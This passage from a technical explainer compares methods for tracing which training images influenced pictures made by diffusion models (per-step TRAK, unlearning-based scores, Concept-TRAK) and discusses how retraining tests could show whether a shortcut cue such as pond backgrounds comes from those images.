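A sound derivation is therefore not enough reason to trust a list of influential images, and a method that works on one model may not work on another. Wang and colleagues tried D-TRAK's substitution in their own method, and it made the results worse. Anyone who uses these scores to explain a cue in a large generator is relying on tests done on much smaller models or in fine-tuning.

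### Attribution to a single denoising step

The background and main subject of a generated picture may form at different times and depend on different training images. Georgiev and colleagues therefore trace individual denoising steps to training images. They stop the generator partway, finish the picture many times from that point, and count how many results contain a given feature.

Researchers studied one picture of a horse generated by a model trained on CIFAR-10. The share of results containing a horse rose steeply between steps 650 and 500, counting down from 1,000. To find which training photographs influenced the model at a given step, the researchers applied TRAK to the model's estimate of the finished picture at that step. Around step 575, the photographs with the strongest positive influence began to show horses. After about step 500, those with the strongest negative influence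 also showed horses. The picture was almost certain to contain a horse by then, so the researchers suggest that these photographs were pushing it towards a different horse, such as one of another colour.

A training photograph can therefore resemble the generated picture and still have made the model less likely to produce it. Someone who looked only at the photographs would probably mistake similarity for positive influence.

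The same procedure could show when the water in a duck picture is settled, and whether that happens before the bird is recognisable. Georgiev and colleagues found that features also formed within a short interval in Stable Diffusion 2. To check their scores, they removed up to 1,000 training images, retrained the model, and used the new model only between steps 400 and 300. Removing images chosen by score changed the results more than removing the images most similar to the picture, whether similarity was measured by CLIP or by pixels.

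### Unlearning the generated picture

Wang and colleagues reverse the usual procedure. Instead of removing training images and checking the generated picture, they make the model forget the generated picture and check which training images it now handles worse. The update is

θ ← θ + (α/N) · F⁻¹ · ∇L(x; θ)

where L is the loss on the generated picture x, α sets the step size and N is the number of training images. Moving the weights in this direction raises the loss on the picture. F estimates how much each weight matters for the training data, so the update mostly spares weights that other images need. The score of each training image is the amount by which its own loss rises:

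score(i) = L(xᵢ; θ_new) − L(xᵢ; θ)

Forgetting a picture took about two minutes, but measuring the loss on every training image took about 20 hours.

The researchers then ran a compute-intensive test. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the highest-ranked training images according to each method and retrained the model from scratch. All the experiments with these models took about 77,000 GPU hours. In the table, better results are a larger rise in the loss on the generated picture and a lower CLIP similarity between the new picture and the old one. DINO is an image encoder that ranks the training images only by how similar they look to the generated picture.

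| Images removed by | Rise in loss (× 1,000), 500 removed | Rise in loss (× 1,000), 4,000 removed | Similarity, 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.79 |
| DINO similarity | 4.8 | 8.1 | 0.63 |
| TRAK | 5.2 | 7.1 | 0.75 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 9.6 | 0.64 |
| Unlearning | 5.6 | 9.8 | 0.64 |

Removing the images ranked highest by unlearning raised the loss most, though only slightly more than removing those ranked highest by D-TRAK. Removing unlearning's top 500 images, 0.42 percent of the dataset, raised the loss as much as removing about 57,500 random ones.

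DINO did surprisingly well at choosing images to remove. Removing the 4,000 it selected changed the picture about as much as removing those selected by D-TRAK or unlearning, so looking for similar photographs can be a practical way to choose what to remove. But DINO has no access to the generator and would return the same list for one that had never trained on those photographs. The list alone therefore can't show that they influenced the picture, and the evidence for that came from retraining the generator without them.

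### Attributing one part of a picture

A cue is only part of a picture, so a method that attributes the whole picture may return photographs that match something else in it. A simple remedy, used by Georgiev and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, is to ignore the loss outside a chosen region. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a stop sign and a motorcycle in the same picture were traced to different training photographs. An experimenter could select the pond behind a duck in the same way, but not a cue without an outline, such as evening light. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) lists attribution of regions and concepts among recent developments.

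*Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) isolates a concept through the prompt. To isolate Pikachu in a pencil drawing, it compares the model's predictions for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing". The difference gives a direction for Pikachu, much as guidance computes a direction for a whole prompt. A training image scores highly if training on it changes the weights in a way that matches this direction.

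The researchers tested the method on a diffusion model trained on red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, but no red triangles. The model could still draw red triangles on request. For each one, they checked whether the ten highest-ranked training images had the right shape or colour.

| Method | Right shape | Right colour |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-TRAK | 80% | 90% |
| D-TRAK | 100% | 0% |
| TRAK | 60% | 30% |

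D-TRAK's top images were always triangles and never red, so they must all have been blue triangles. It evidently missed the red circles that the model must have learned the colour from. Similarly, a method that attributes a whole picture of a duck on a pond might return only photographs of ducks and miss other pictures from which the model learned to draw ponds.

However, this test checks only what the retrieved images show. A program that searched for triangles would score 100 percent on shape without any access to the generator, so the test can reward similarity instead of influence. It could also count correct results as errors. If a model had learned "howling" partly from moonlit landscapes, a correct list might include them, but they would fail the test because nothing in them howls.

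The same uncertainty affects a test with big cats in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For pictures of jaguars, only 18.8 percent of Concept-TRAK's top-ranked training images showed jaguars, and some of the others showed similar animals, such as tigers. Park and colleagues suggest the model may have learned about jaguars partly from these animals. The method may also have confused animals that look alike, and only retraining the model without the tigers could settle the question.

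In another test, they knew which images the method should find. They taught Stable Diffusion 1.4 a new word from a few example pictures while keeping the rest of the model fixed, so pictures made with that word depended on those examples. In a trial with 48 generated pictures, Concept-TRAK found the examples among 100,000 other images 95.5 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for plain TRAK. This is better evidence of influence, but a cue usually comes from thousands of ordinary photographs and has no special word.

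Averaging scores over many pictures seems more useful for tracing a recurring cue than studying one picture. When Park and colleagues averaged the scores for 256 pictures that shared a shape or colour, the training images D-TRAK ranked highest always had that shape or colour. But they varied the other features at random, so those features averaged out. Water behind ducks would not average out, because it appears in nearly every duck picture.

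### From the source of a cue to its use

Models A and B in the duck example were trained on the same 1,000 photographs. For the prompt "a duck", a perfect attribution method could trace the water to the same 450 photographs in both models, although only Model B has the shortcut. The method would show where the link between ducks and water came from, but not whether the setting affects which bird the model draws.

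Knowing the source can still help developers. If most of the ponds came from a single photo agency, developers could add pictures from elsewhere or reweight the existing ones. Outsiders can rarely trace cues this way for commercial generators, because it requires both the model's weights and its training images.

A retraining test for a cue would also have to measure whether the cue still appears across many pictures, whereas the tests described here mostly measured whether one picture changed. After Wang and colleagues removed 4,000 training images, the target pictures had a similarity of 0.61 to the originals, compared with 0.83 for pictures from related captions. In one example, a model could no longer reproduce a particular picture of a bus but still drew other buses. Similarly, removing the photographs that led a model to draw a pond in one picture of a duck would probably leave ponds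 in most of its other duck pictures.

An experimenter could instead combine the scores for the water in many duck pictures, remove the highest-ranked photographs, retrain the model, and count how often water still appears. As a control, the experimenter would retrain another model after removing the same number of random duck photographs. Planting a known correlation in the training data would provide a check on the list of ranked photographs. All three models should also be given the prompt "a duck on land". If the original and control models generated hens, but the model retrained without the highest-ranked photographs generated ducks, those photographs had contributed to the shortcut as well as to the water in the pictures.
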